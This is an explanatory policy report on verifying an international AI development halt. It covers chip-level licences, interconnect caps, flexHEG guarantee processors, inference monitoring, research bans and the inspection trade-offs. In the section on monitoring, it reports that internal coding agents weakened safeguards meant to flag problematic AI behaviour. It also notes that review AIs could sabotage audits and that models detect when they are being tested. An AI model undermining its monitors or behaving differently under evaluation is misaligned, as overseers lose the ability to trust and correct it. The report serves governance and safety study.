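*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit data exchange between chips. In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each to exchange data at high speed only with the others. The chips stop working if they detect new partners or altered built-in software. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator can change how many partners each chip may have. Encrypting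 all traffic between chips could enforce either rule, because a chip without the right key couldn't read what the others sent.

The fixed set has a practical drawback, since chips in large clusters often fail and somebody has to replace them without letting unauthorised ones join. Both versions also have a weakness that matters a great deal against a state. A few compromised chips could pass the averaged changes from one pod to the next, so an attacker wouldn't need to break every chip.

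The size of the cap also matters. Ansari describes a proposal that grew out of a US Commerce Department consultation and would limit traffic outside a pod to one gigabyte per second, about 75 times what the economical training run needs.

### Slower chips and longer numbers

The MIRI draft would let its technical body limit the chips' speed, memory traffic and arithmetic precision. Scher and colleagues don't suggest values for any of these limits.

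A limit on arithmetic speed would slow training more than generating answers, because chips generating answers spend much of their time waiting for memory. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and inference uses 20%. A limit of 20% would leave that inference unaffected and double the training time. A 12-day run would then take 24 days, which gives inspectors longer to find it but hardly prevents it. The limit would also slow the reading of long prompts, which uses the arithmetic circuits more heavily.

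Limits on precision would separate AI from other computing. Neural networks work with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, while many physical simulations need 64 bits. A weather centre could accept chips that did only 64-bit arithmetic, but training a model on them would be much slower. By NVIDIA's published figures, an H100 is about thirty times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. Even so, 100,000 H100s limited to 64-bit arithmetic could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days. The restriction would also make the chips impractical for running chatbots, so it suits only buildings that have no reason to do AI work.

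A more thorough option is to manufacture chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates this at medium readiness, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice. The change would not affect chips that data centres already have.

### Licences that run out

A chip could also stop working unless somebody keeps giving it permission. Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) works roughly like this:

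1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops functioning.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling essential circuitry, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ansari says 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but suspects that protecting them against physical attack would take more room. In a milder version from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar idea in processors with features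 that customers pay to unlock.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would issue each licence for a set number of FLOP, so an authority could eventually stop every chip by no longer renewing licences. But the same FLOP allowance could be used for a chatbot or a forbidden training run. Before renewing a licence, the authority would need other evidence of what the chips had been doing.

Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. But if a government expelled the inspectors just after 100,000 H100s had received three-day licences, the chips could perform another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 26 times the MIRI limit, before they stopped. One-hour licences would reduce that to about a third of the limit, but then an hour's network failure could shut down a hospital's software.

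The secret key would also become a very valuable target. A thief could license any chip indefinitely, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie's precautions include backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures that require several independent parties to cooperate.

### A chip that reports on itself

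O'Gara and colleagues describe meters that count a chip's operations. The chip signs the totals with a secret key stored inside it, so a verifier with the matching public key can confirm that the totals came from that chip and that nobody altered them on the way.

The H100 has some of the necessary parts, including counters that track its operations and cryptographic keys that NVIDIA builds into the chip during manufacture. But the counters were designed for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Even a genuine report covers only one chip. An operator could submit reports from some of the chips in a training run and leave out the rest, so the verifier needs a complete register of chips and a report from every chip on it.

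*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious system of this kind, known as flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, and all data and instructions would have to pass through that processor. Breaking into the enclosure would trigger the erasure of the secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

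The guarantee processor could count the operations that went into a model and combine its count with the counts from other sealed chips. An inspector would receive a signed statement such as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP", without learning the exact number or seeing the model. The chips might also be able to certify that none of them had ever helped train a model above the limit. If the count stayed with the model's parameters, a developer could no longer evade the limit by dividing one long run into many short ones.

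Petrie and colleagues offer governments a choice between verification and enforcement. In a verification system, the guarantee processor only reports. In an enforcement system, it blocks work that breaks a set of rules, for example by stopping a training run at the limit. Changing the rules would take a software update signed by certain key states or by a large majority of all participating states. Updates might be due every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working.

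The system can apply a rule only if the forbidden work differs technically from the permitted work. A rule based on the number of training operations meets that condition, but a ban on harmful uses often doesn't, because a program that looks for security holes does the same computing whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Ansari adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip by handling all its input and output.

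### How much of this exists

In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. Engineers could build a mechanism rated "near-term" without fundamental research. One rated "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype, and one rated "speculative" is only a concept.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Network equipment that limits the size of a cluster | Near-term |
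| Connection limits built into the chips | Speculative |
| Secure operation counters on the chip | Needs research |
| Signed reports using features already on sale | Near-term |
| Signed reports that could withstand a hostile state | Needs research |
| FlexHEG reports | Needs research |
| Off-switches and licences built into the chips | Needs research |
| Remote switch-off | Needs research, and politically speculative |
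| Training that starts only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

Ansari gives no separate rating for limits on speed or precision. Barnett and colleagues reached a similar overall view in July 2025, rating controls installed at the data centre as highly ready and hardware-enabled mechanisms as low in readiness, a grade they reserve for ideas that lack even a functional prototype. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could have data-rate caps in network equipment ready in less than two years.

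The best-known timetable comes from a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) for the think tank CNAS. It distinguishes three kinds of chip owner: those with little reason to attack their chips, those who would attack them secretly, and those who would attack them openly. According to Scher and colleagues, the report estimates that it would take two to five years to develop good protection against capable states that would cheat secretly because they feared being caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Replacing enough of the old chips with new ones could then take another four years.

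Serious development doesn't appear to have begun. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by November 2025, so they counted the full two to five years of development from then. On that estimate, the technology would arrive between late 2027 and late 2030, and chips containing it would be widespread between 2031 and 2034. Ansari cites a slightly shorter development time from the same report, 18 months to four years.

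Since 2024, companies have mostly built tools that observe chips rather than limit them. NVIDIA's new software reports where chips are, and the trials by Amodo and Lucid Computing monitor racks of existing servers. The proposed Chip Security Act wouldn't change this much, since the text Rehman quotes requires evidence of where a chip has gone, not of what it is computing.

### The chips already in use

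A halt that began soon would have to deal with chips that have none of these features. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Governments could fit them with new equipment, keep inspectors beside them or switch them off.

Engineers might retrofit whole servers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the network card, which already handles a server's outside traffic, could do the guarantee processor's job for all the chips in the machine. At first, locks, seals and cameras would replace the custom enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think a version of flexHEG could be ready for retrofitting after less than two years of design and testing. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They say some external devices could work with insecure chips, but the strongest would need redesigned parts around them, and a system that relied on the chips' own security might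 require replacing the chips altogether.

Scher and colleagues think retrofitting the chips could take one to two years if governments had already located them. With eight chips to a server, that would mean modifying 3,500 to 7,000 servers a day. No supplier has tried anything on that scale, and inspectors would have to check the work.

Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, as the MIRI draft provides, or the chips would have to be turned off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a shutdown as the dependable last resort, because once the chips are in monitored buildings, someone can cut each building's power from a single point. Cutting the power requires no cryptography, but it also stops the permitted work.

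### Attackers who own the chip

Under a halt, the government that wants to defeat the mechanism may have the chip in its own laboratory, whereas most computer security is designed to stop remote attackers. CNAS warns that companies don't usually design commercial versions of these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. Intel designed SGX, its secure processing area, specifically to protect data from the rest of the machine, but it had a long series of flaws.

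Ansari replies that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. A state laboratory could probe a chip's circuits or rewire them with an ion beam, but it would struggle to do this to thousands of chips, and the work would leave traces. Petrie and colleagues suggest dismantling randomly chosen components to look for changes. If a government had altered 1,000 chips out of 100,000, examining 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 2025 prices, the destroyed chips would cost about $9 million.

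This reply is much weaker for data-rate caps, because a cheat needs to compromise only a few chips to form a bridge. If ten chips in 100,000 were compromised, the same 300 examinations would have only a 3% chance of finding one. It also doesn't help if an attacker steals the licensing key or finds a software flaw that works on every chip.

Sabotage during manufacturing could also affect every chip, and a buyer might not be able to detect it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed. It finds that none is sufficient alone and recommends several layers of protection.

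### Buyers who go elsewhere

If American chips contained an off-switch and Chinese chips didn't, many buyers would have a reason to choose the Chinese ones. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's efforts to make its own chips, and a compulsory off-switch might have the same effect.

O'Gara and colleagues, however, see a way for sellers to gain customers. If a seller could show where its chips were and what they were doing, governments might allow exports that they now forbid. This might appeal to buyers in countries that have trouble getting chips, but it offers little to those who can already buy them freely.

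The objection is strongest when only one country requires these features. A halt that included China would also apply to Chinese factories, and the MIRI draft would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own factories could still leave the agreement and start making unrestricted chips. Making enough of them would take time, and other governments could respond in the meantime.

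### Who holds the switch

A remote switch gives its holder power over every service that depends on the chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so other governments would suspect that the US government could shut down their hospitals, banks or armed forces during a dispute. Chinese officials have already questioned NVIDIA about much weaker tracking features. Ansari considers this a political obstacle that better engineering can't remove.

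Baker et al. and Petrie et al. would both require several parties to approve any enforcement. That helps, but the effect depends on what happens when the parties disagree. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. Because the council must be unanimous, China and the United States could each veto the shutdown of their own chips, so remote shutdown would work only against other countries.

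If licences expired and both the United States and China had to sign every renewal, either could stop the other's data centres by not signing. That would give each a powerful threat in any dispute, even one unrelated to AI, though carrying it out might provoke the other to do the same. If more governments took part and renewals needed only a majority, no single state could block them, but the United States and China would have to let other countries decide whether their chips kept running.

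Governments could avoid giving anyone an off switch by choosing flexHEG's verification system, which only reports. They would lose the automatic stop and would have to respond to violations themselves, with sanctions or force. Petrie and colleagues expect that a fully automatic version, in which the chips assessed compliance without human involvement, would look like a violation of sovereignty. A data-rate cap in the network equipment is less threatening than a licence, but also less secure, because the country that owns the building can always remove it. Inspectors can see if the country has done so.

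## When running a model or a small experiment is the danger

Engineers designed current probes, data-rate caps and off-switches to expose or prevent large training runs. Even if these all worked perfectly, operators could still run every model that existed when the halt began, and anybody could train small models without approval. The halt would be safe only if neither activity could lead to superintelligence.

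Scher and colleagues' approach to inference relied on existing models being weak. They wrote that, as of August 2025, these models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They thought it much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They didn't know how hard it would be to monitor inference, but warned that it would get harder, and might become impossible, the longer models kept improving before a halt.

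### Models that do AI research

Models have improved for another sixteen months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much the company's coding agents speed up its research. A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running programs. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

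| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

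OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. A task of a few hours is also a small part of a research project, and somebody still has to decide what to try and whether the result means anything. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company maintains "humans are still central to AI development".

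In answer to a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher nonetheless said they would give up 30% of their team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down and wanted mandatory safety rules.

A halt that began now would leave these models running, so the judgement of August 2025 is no longer a good reason to leave inference alone. OpenAI's figures suggest that a secret project could manage with fewer people, and so fewer potential whistleblowers, though they don't show that agents could carry on frontier research by themselves.

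It is less clear how much progress agents could make without large experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing holds back frontier research, and that earlier analyses disagree. A thousand agents under a halt would produce ideas that nobody could test if the shortage matters a great deal, but if it matters little, a secret project would need hardly anything except inference.

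Running a trained model takes few chips. By the figures Scher and Thiergart used for Llama 3.1, 16 H100s can generate about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 agents producing 50 tokens a second each, day and night. A cluster that small would stay off the register. Its owner would also need the parameters of a capable model. AI companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, but Scher doubts their security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

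### Which model, for whom and for what

Suppose two customers ask the same model to make a training program run faster. One is a hospital working on a system that reads X-rays, and the other is a front for a secret laboratory. To tell them apart, a verifier would need to know three things that hardly matter when the only concern is training:

- **The model.** An old model that can't do useful research needs little watching, while one that can needs a lot.
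- **The customer.** A laboratory could divide its research among hundreds of accounts, so that each request looked like routine programming.
- **The work.** Only the text of the requests and answers, and the programs the agent runs, can show whether the model is designing a better training method.

Physical signals can't show what a model's output is for. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is writing a poem or a new training algorithm. A current probe can help show that the chip is running inference, but not what the output means. Network taps keep only hashes, and re-running an answer in a sealed room shows only which model wrote it. A program in that room would also have to read the answer to determine its purpose.

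Scher suggests that verifiers run classifiers over all prompts, outputs and uses of software tools. Checking only a random sample would take less work. A project with 1,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day. That is a little under 1% of the traffic of the chatbot service in the earlier examples, so a sample of 300 passages would have about a 93% chance of including some of the project's work.

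The classifier would still have to recognise it. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary passages, the sample would yield about three false flags a day, along with two or three real ones at best. Somebody would have to read further to tell them apart, and the hospital's engineers might look as suspicious as the secret laboratory. Users can also disguise their requests, much as they already use carefully worded prompts to get past models' safeguards. The classifier also can't check traffic on chips that the verifier hasn't found.

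AI companies already screen how people use their models, for example to catch attempts to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from 18 November, describes close monitoring of models that staff use internally and protection against misuse by customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for the company's new monitoring at about 20%, the level of overhead that Shavit expected companies to resist.

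Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to their list of forbidden uses. Proving to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. A company that screens its customers wants the screening to work, whereas under a halt the company or its government might be the one hiding research. The operator's own AI agents could also interfere with the monitoring. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

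The verifier could avoid reading anybody's text by letting chips run only approved models that can't do AI research. But showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Developers can remove relevant material from the training data, try to make a model forget it, or train the model to refuse, but Scher says all of these methods still face serious problems. Chips would also have to prove which model they were running. The nearest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

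For new models, Scher suggests capping programming code at 5% of the training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. These rules would not affect models that already exist. Removing those from service would also take away the coding assistants that many businesses use.

However, inspectors can monitor everything an AI agent does with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face for monitoring a person that closely.

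### How quickly small runs catch up

The MIRI draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP free, because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. That could change through algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that let developers do more with less computing. The threefold yearly saving that Scher and colleagues assume comes from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). A run at the free limit is a hundred times smaller than one at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the time it takes to catch up is:

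Years = log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2

On this estimate, by early 2031 sixteen unregistered H100s could train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, in a run that takes about a week and needs no approval. That model would still be somewhat weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download.

The same improvement would matter more at the ceiling, where a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models. Inspectors would review the code for a run at the ceiling and could refuse any unfamiliar method, but nobody would review the code for the small run.

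Newer estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several, including one based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a hard science test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched earlier ones with less training. The last column below shows the same formula applied to each rate.

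| Basis of the estimate | Saving per year | Years for 10²² FLOP to match 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| The MIRI draft's figure | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Pre-training of 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (range 1.8 to 6.3) | 4.7 (2.5 to 7.9) |
| Price of running open models | 3.2 times (range 1.5 to 6.8) | 3.9 (2.4 to 10.7) |
| Direct comparison of models | about 10 times (range 2 to 400) | 2 (9 months to 6.6 years) |

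The first two rows aren't independent, because the draft's figure is a rounded version of the one below it. The price estimate is separate evidence and is close to both, but it measures the cost of running models, not training them. The fastest estimate is the weakest, because *Rosetta Stone* had few models to compare and calls the method "quite unreliable".

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes the idea that algorithmic efficiency improves at a single rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold over a decade. The individual improvements measured in the newer study together account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.3 times a year. The gain also depended on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have become only 20 times more efficient in ten years, less than hardware improved over the same period.

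This is encouraging for a halt, since many of the best-known improvements may do little for the small runs that remain unrestricted. But a run of 10²² FLOP is a million times larger than one of 10¹⁶, so the lowest figure doesn't apply to it directly. The true compute saving at the limit for unrestricted runs is probably between the two figures.

The study also found that most of the progress came from very few changes. The largest was the switch from an older design that processed the words in a passage one at a time to the transformer, which processes them all together. On a logarithmic scale, this switch accounted for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 training sizes. The average rate of progress may therefore be a poor guide to the future. Algorithms could improve little during years of a halt, and then one discovery could remove most of the halt's safety margin.

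It took a large, legal and well-funded industry to achieve even the past rate of progress. Scher guesses that total effort would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level if the research became a crime. On the crude assumption that progress would slow in proportion, a hundredfold saving would take at least 42 years. Scher calls the estimate of effort speculative, and AI agents might replace many of the people who stopped.

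### Why the draft restricts research

Lowering the FLOP limits and the registration size every year would only postpone the problem. Scher and colleagues conclude that only a draconian system of checks could last more than a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, and about different approaches to AI that might need very little computing.

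Article VIII of their draft therefore restricts five kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training models across many unmonitored sites, or of evading the FLOP limits
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would decide which projects within these fields may continue under monitoring and which are banned. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

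Many useful experiments are too small for the limits on training to catch. Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, studied the algorithmic improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is a tenth of the amount the draft leaves unrestricted. Eight H100s could do that much computation in about a day and a half, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

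People in the industry say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in larger models, so a researcher who wants to advance the frontier must eventually test them at scale. The larger test would be easier to detect.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's paper lists 28 measures that could give governments more confidence that nobody is doing forbidden research. It covers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups working for ideological reasons.

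| What the measures cover | Number | Examples | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Mostly established methods, but a small project leaves few traces |
| Declared laboratories | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registered research plans, signed statements from staff | Some could start at once, while automated review needs safeguards against deception |
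| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of inference, lists of approved models | Most need further development, and none covers hidden chips |
| The spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Protecting secret algorithms, keeping research-capable models from spreading | Delays a secret project without revealing it |

Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense, including all three in the last row. Scher counts them because they would still make a violation less likely.

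Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other precedents are weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a challenge inspection at any site, but none ever has. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take lie-detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

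Interviews look practical because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview all 5,000 once a year by seeing 20 each working day. To interview the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, they would need to see 280 a day. Tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, far too many to interview.

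At declared laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and experiment records and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. The inspectors would need to know that it had read everything, that nobody had tricked it and that it wasn't sabotaging the review. Sabotage is a plausible worry after the incident with OpenAI's agents. A much simpler measure is to have several employees from different departments sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This costs little but, as Scher concedes, wouldn't stop a competent cheat.

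Reviewing the code for large training runs may be the most useful of the measures that involve chips. A secret group could discover a better method on eight hidden H100s, but it would probably need a large cluster to build a powerful model with that method, and inspectors would be watching nearly all large clusters. If they checked every training program for unfamiliar methods, the group would find it hard to use its discovery. Code review wouldn't help if the group also had a large secret data centre, or if the method was so efficient that eight chips were enough.

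Inspectors could also test models for improvements that the declared computing doesn't explain. But researchers can't predict precisely how capable a model should be, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A surprising score would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

Workload classifiers would be of limited use. They might help enforce a ban on all new training, but most realistic definitions of forbidden research depend on an experiment's purpose, which its power draw can't reveal.

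Scher remains uncertain whether countries could verify a research ban. Secret data centres are the greatest concern, because a project could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do the research. Today such a project also needs human experts, who might reveal it, but once AI can do their work, it needs only the chips and a copy of the model.

### The case against a ban

A research ban restricts what people may study, teach and publish, so many scientists would oppose it even if they supported limits on large training runs. Scher and colleagues call the idea controversial, say they are "not excited" about it, and defend it only as necessary to stop superintelligence. For governments that want severe penalties, the draft suggests the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a template. That act allowed death or imprisonment for people who disclosed nuclear secrets with treasonous intent.

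That law also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. AI knowledge would be harder to control, because private companies and universities around the world already have much of it.

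The boundaries are also vague. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence, but researchers often can't tell in advance where their work will lead. Suppose a hospital's engineers find a way to train their X-ray system with a tenth of the computing. Their application is permitted, but the same method might also reduce the computing needed to train a general-purpose model. Under the draft, they could ask the technical body for a ruling and report an accidental discovery in confidence, but they might not be allowed to publish it.

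Scher's paper doesn't specify which research a treaty should ban, so it can't determine how well the ban would work. A narrow ban would miss important discoveries, while a broad one would cover a lot of harmless work. Scher also warns that governments could use the checks to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. This risk is much higher with software that monitors researchers' computers than with whistleblower programmes, where it is small.

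A ban could also hinder the safety research that a halt is supposed to allow time for. Methods for controlling models often make them more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop the practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which helped turn raw language models into popular chatbots. The draft allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no matching exception for safety research. The article also restricts all approaches to AI beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues fear today's models partly because nobody can see how they reach their decisions, but their draft could ban the search for AI that is easier to understand.

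Safety researchers could still study existing models, train small ones freely and ask for permission to do more. The technical body could also exempt safety work, though it would then have to decide which projects qualified.

Opponents can reasonably doubt that a ban would bind everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers, and that such a group could escape notice. Most researchers want legal, respectable jobs, so a ban would probably slow open research a great deal even if inspectors couldn't verify compliance well. A secret state laboratory has much less reason to worry about the law or its reputation. Each government might therefore suspect that its rival's scientists had kept working after its own had stopped.

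The longer a halt lasts, the more it needs the ban. If the computing needed for a given result fell threefold each year, then after two years a run of 10²² FLOP would match one of about 9 × 10²² today, still less than a tenth of the ceiling. At the fastest estimate, tenfold a year, the same run would match one at the ceiling after two years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and at every rate in the table, limits on computing alone would fail long before then.

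## What inspection would reveal, and who bears the cost

Cameras, current probes, network taps and interviews all give outsiders more information than whether someone has broken the rules, so a government could obey a halt and still refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance.

An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also expose things the state needs to protect. Political scientists call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to arm less while keeping the balance between them the same. The usual explanation for the lack of such deals is the fear of secret cheating, but states very rarely let inspectors go anywhere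 at any time, which would remove that fear.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein's government still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections that did take place never reassured other governments, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, because they could count them by spying, without inspections.

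### How much access a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model in which one state might secretly arm while another watches. If we ignore the lower value of gains that come later, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

(p + m × (1 − p)) × L ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds within a given period, and m is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. L is what the cheat loses when the deal collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

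Suppose L is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, the monitors need to catch 11% of attempts. That rises to 38% if the chance of success is 20%, and to 71% if it is 30%. The faster a country could turn its chips to forbidden work, the more the other side's inspectors need to see.

The model also implies a limit on access. Past that limit, the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned, either to attack or to build up its own forces. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than the limit allows.

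A halt depends heavily on G, the gain from building superintelligence, and G depends on what each government believes. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would see no gain in building it, so modest monitoring would be enough to ensure it complied, but one that expected to control superintelligence and dominate its rivals might see an enormous gain. Neither side can be sure what the other believes, so each has to plan for a rival that thinks it can win.

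The model assumes that monitors never raise false alarms. Sensors on AI chips do raise them, and each one gives the inspecting side a reason to ask for more access.

### Four kinds of site

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where a state keeps other secrets alongside the thing it has agreed to limit. AI data centres vary a good deal in how many such secrets they hold.

| Site | What an inspector could learn | What a rival would gain |
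|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Who rents the chips, how busy they are and how often they fail | A map of which industries and agencies depend on which buildings |
| Frontier laboratory | Training code and data, the pace of experiments, perhaps the model's parameters | Better methods, or a finished model it couldn't train itself |
| Military or intelligence data centre | How much computing the state has, and when use surges | Warning of operations, and targets for sabotage |
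| Hospital or university cluster | Patient records and unpublished research | Little of military value, but personal data and a head start on some research |

At a commercial cloud, inspectors could do much of their work with instruments outside the servers. The remaining risk comes from patterns in records of outages and spare capacity, which Daley points out could show how reliable a country's computing is and how quickly it could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are less risky for a state with a free press and privately run sites, because outsiders already know so much about it. By that reasoning, identical inspections would probably be riskier for China than for the United States.

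Inspection exposes a frontier laboratory to an unusual risk, because a spy who copies a model's parameters has the model, whereas an inspector who learns a tank's weak point still can't build the tank. Scher and Thiergart cite research suggesting that protecting parameters against the most capable states could take many years. Under the MIRI draft, when inspectors reviewed a medium-sized training run, the laboratory would log their access to the data, and they could not take storage devices away. But an inspector could still remember a clever training method, which could help the inspector's own country break the halt.

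For military sites, one concern is attack. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips into fewer buildings, partly because those buildings would be easier to watch and to strike in a crisis. They see this as a deterrent, but a general might see it as a request to give the enemy a list of targets. An enemy would learn little from the list about the largest data centres, which satellites can already find, but much more about small or secret ones.

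Most hospitals own too few chips for the draft to cover them. A university with 200 H100s would be covered and would generally have to move the chips into a larger monitored facility, so its patients' or volunteers' data might be held in a building that belongs to someone else. Scher and colleagues intend the supervised access to protect health records, banking data and trade secrets. Even so, showing patient records to foreign officials would probably require changes to privacy law in many countries.

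Sensors can also reveal secrets. The current-probe traces used to recognise training also depend on the model's design. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's structure and settings from a chip's magnetic field or from intercepted memory traffic. Users' text is most exposed at the network taps, which handle every message before reducing it to a hash. A faulty or sabotaged tap could leak the conversations themselves.

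### Ways to reveal less

Engineers can design instruments that report a conclusion without the data behind it. Suppose the chips in a laboratory send a signed message every hour indicating only whether they are training a model. A rival would still receive 8,760 of these a year, enough to see when each training run began, stalled and ended. One message a year would reveal far less, but it would arrive too late to stop a prohibited run.

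Daley warns that a rival could combine such reports with satellite images, hiring records and research papers, and store them until better AI systems could analyse them. He therefore wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. It is still conjecture that anyone can do this for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

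Coarser sensors might help. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was almost as accurate with only one reading in every 256, so inspectors could discard most of the signal. The readings they kept would presumably reveal less about a model's design, though somebody would have to test that.

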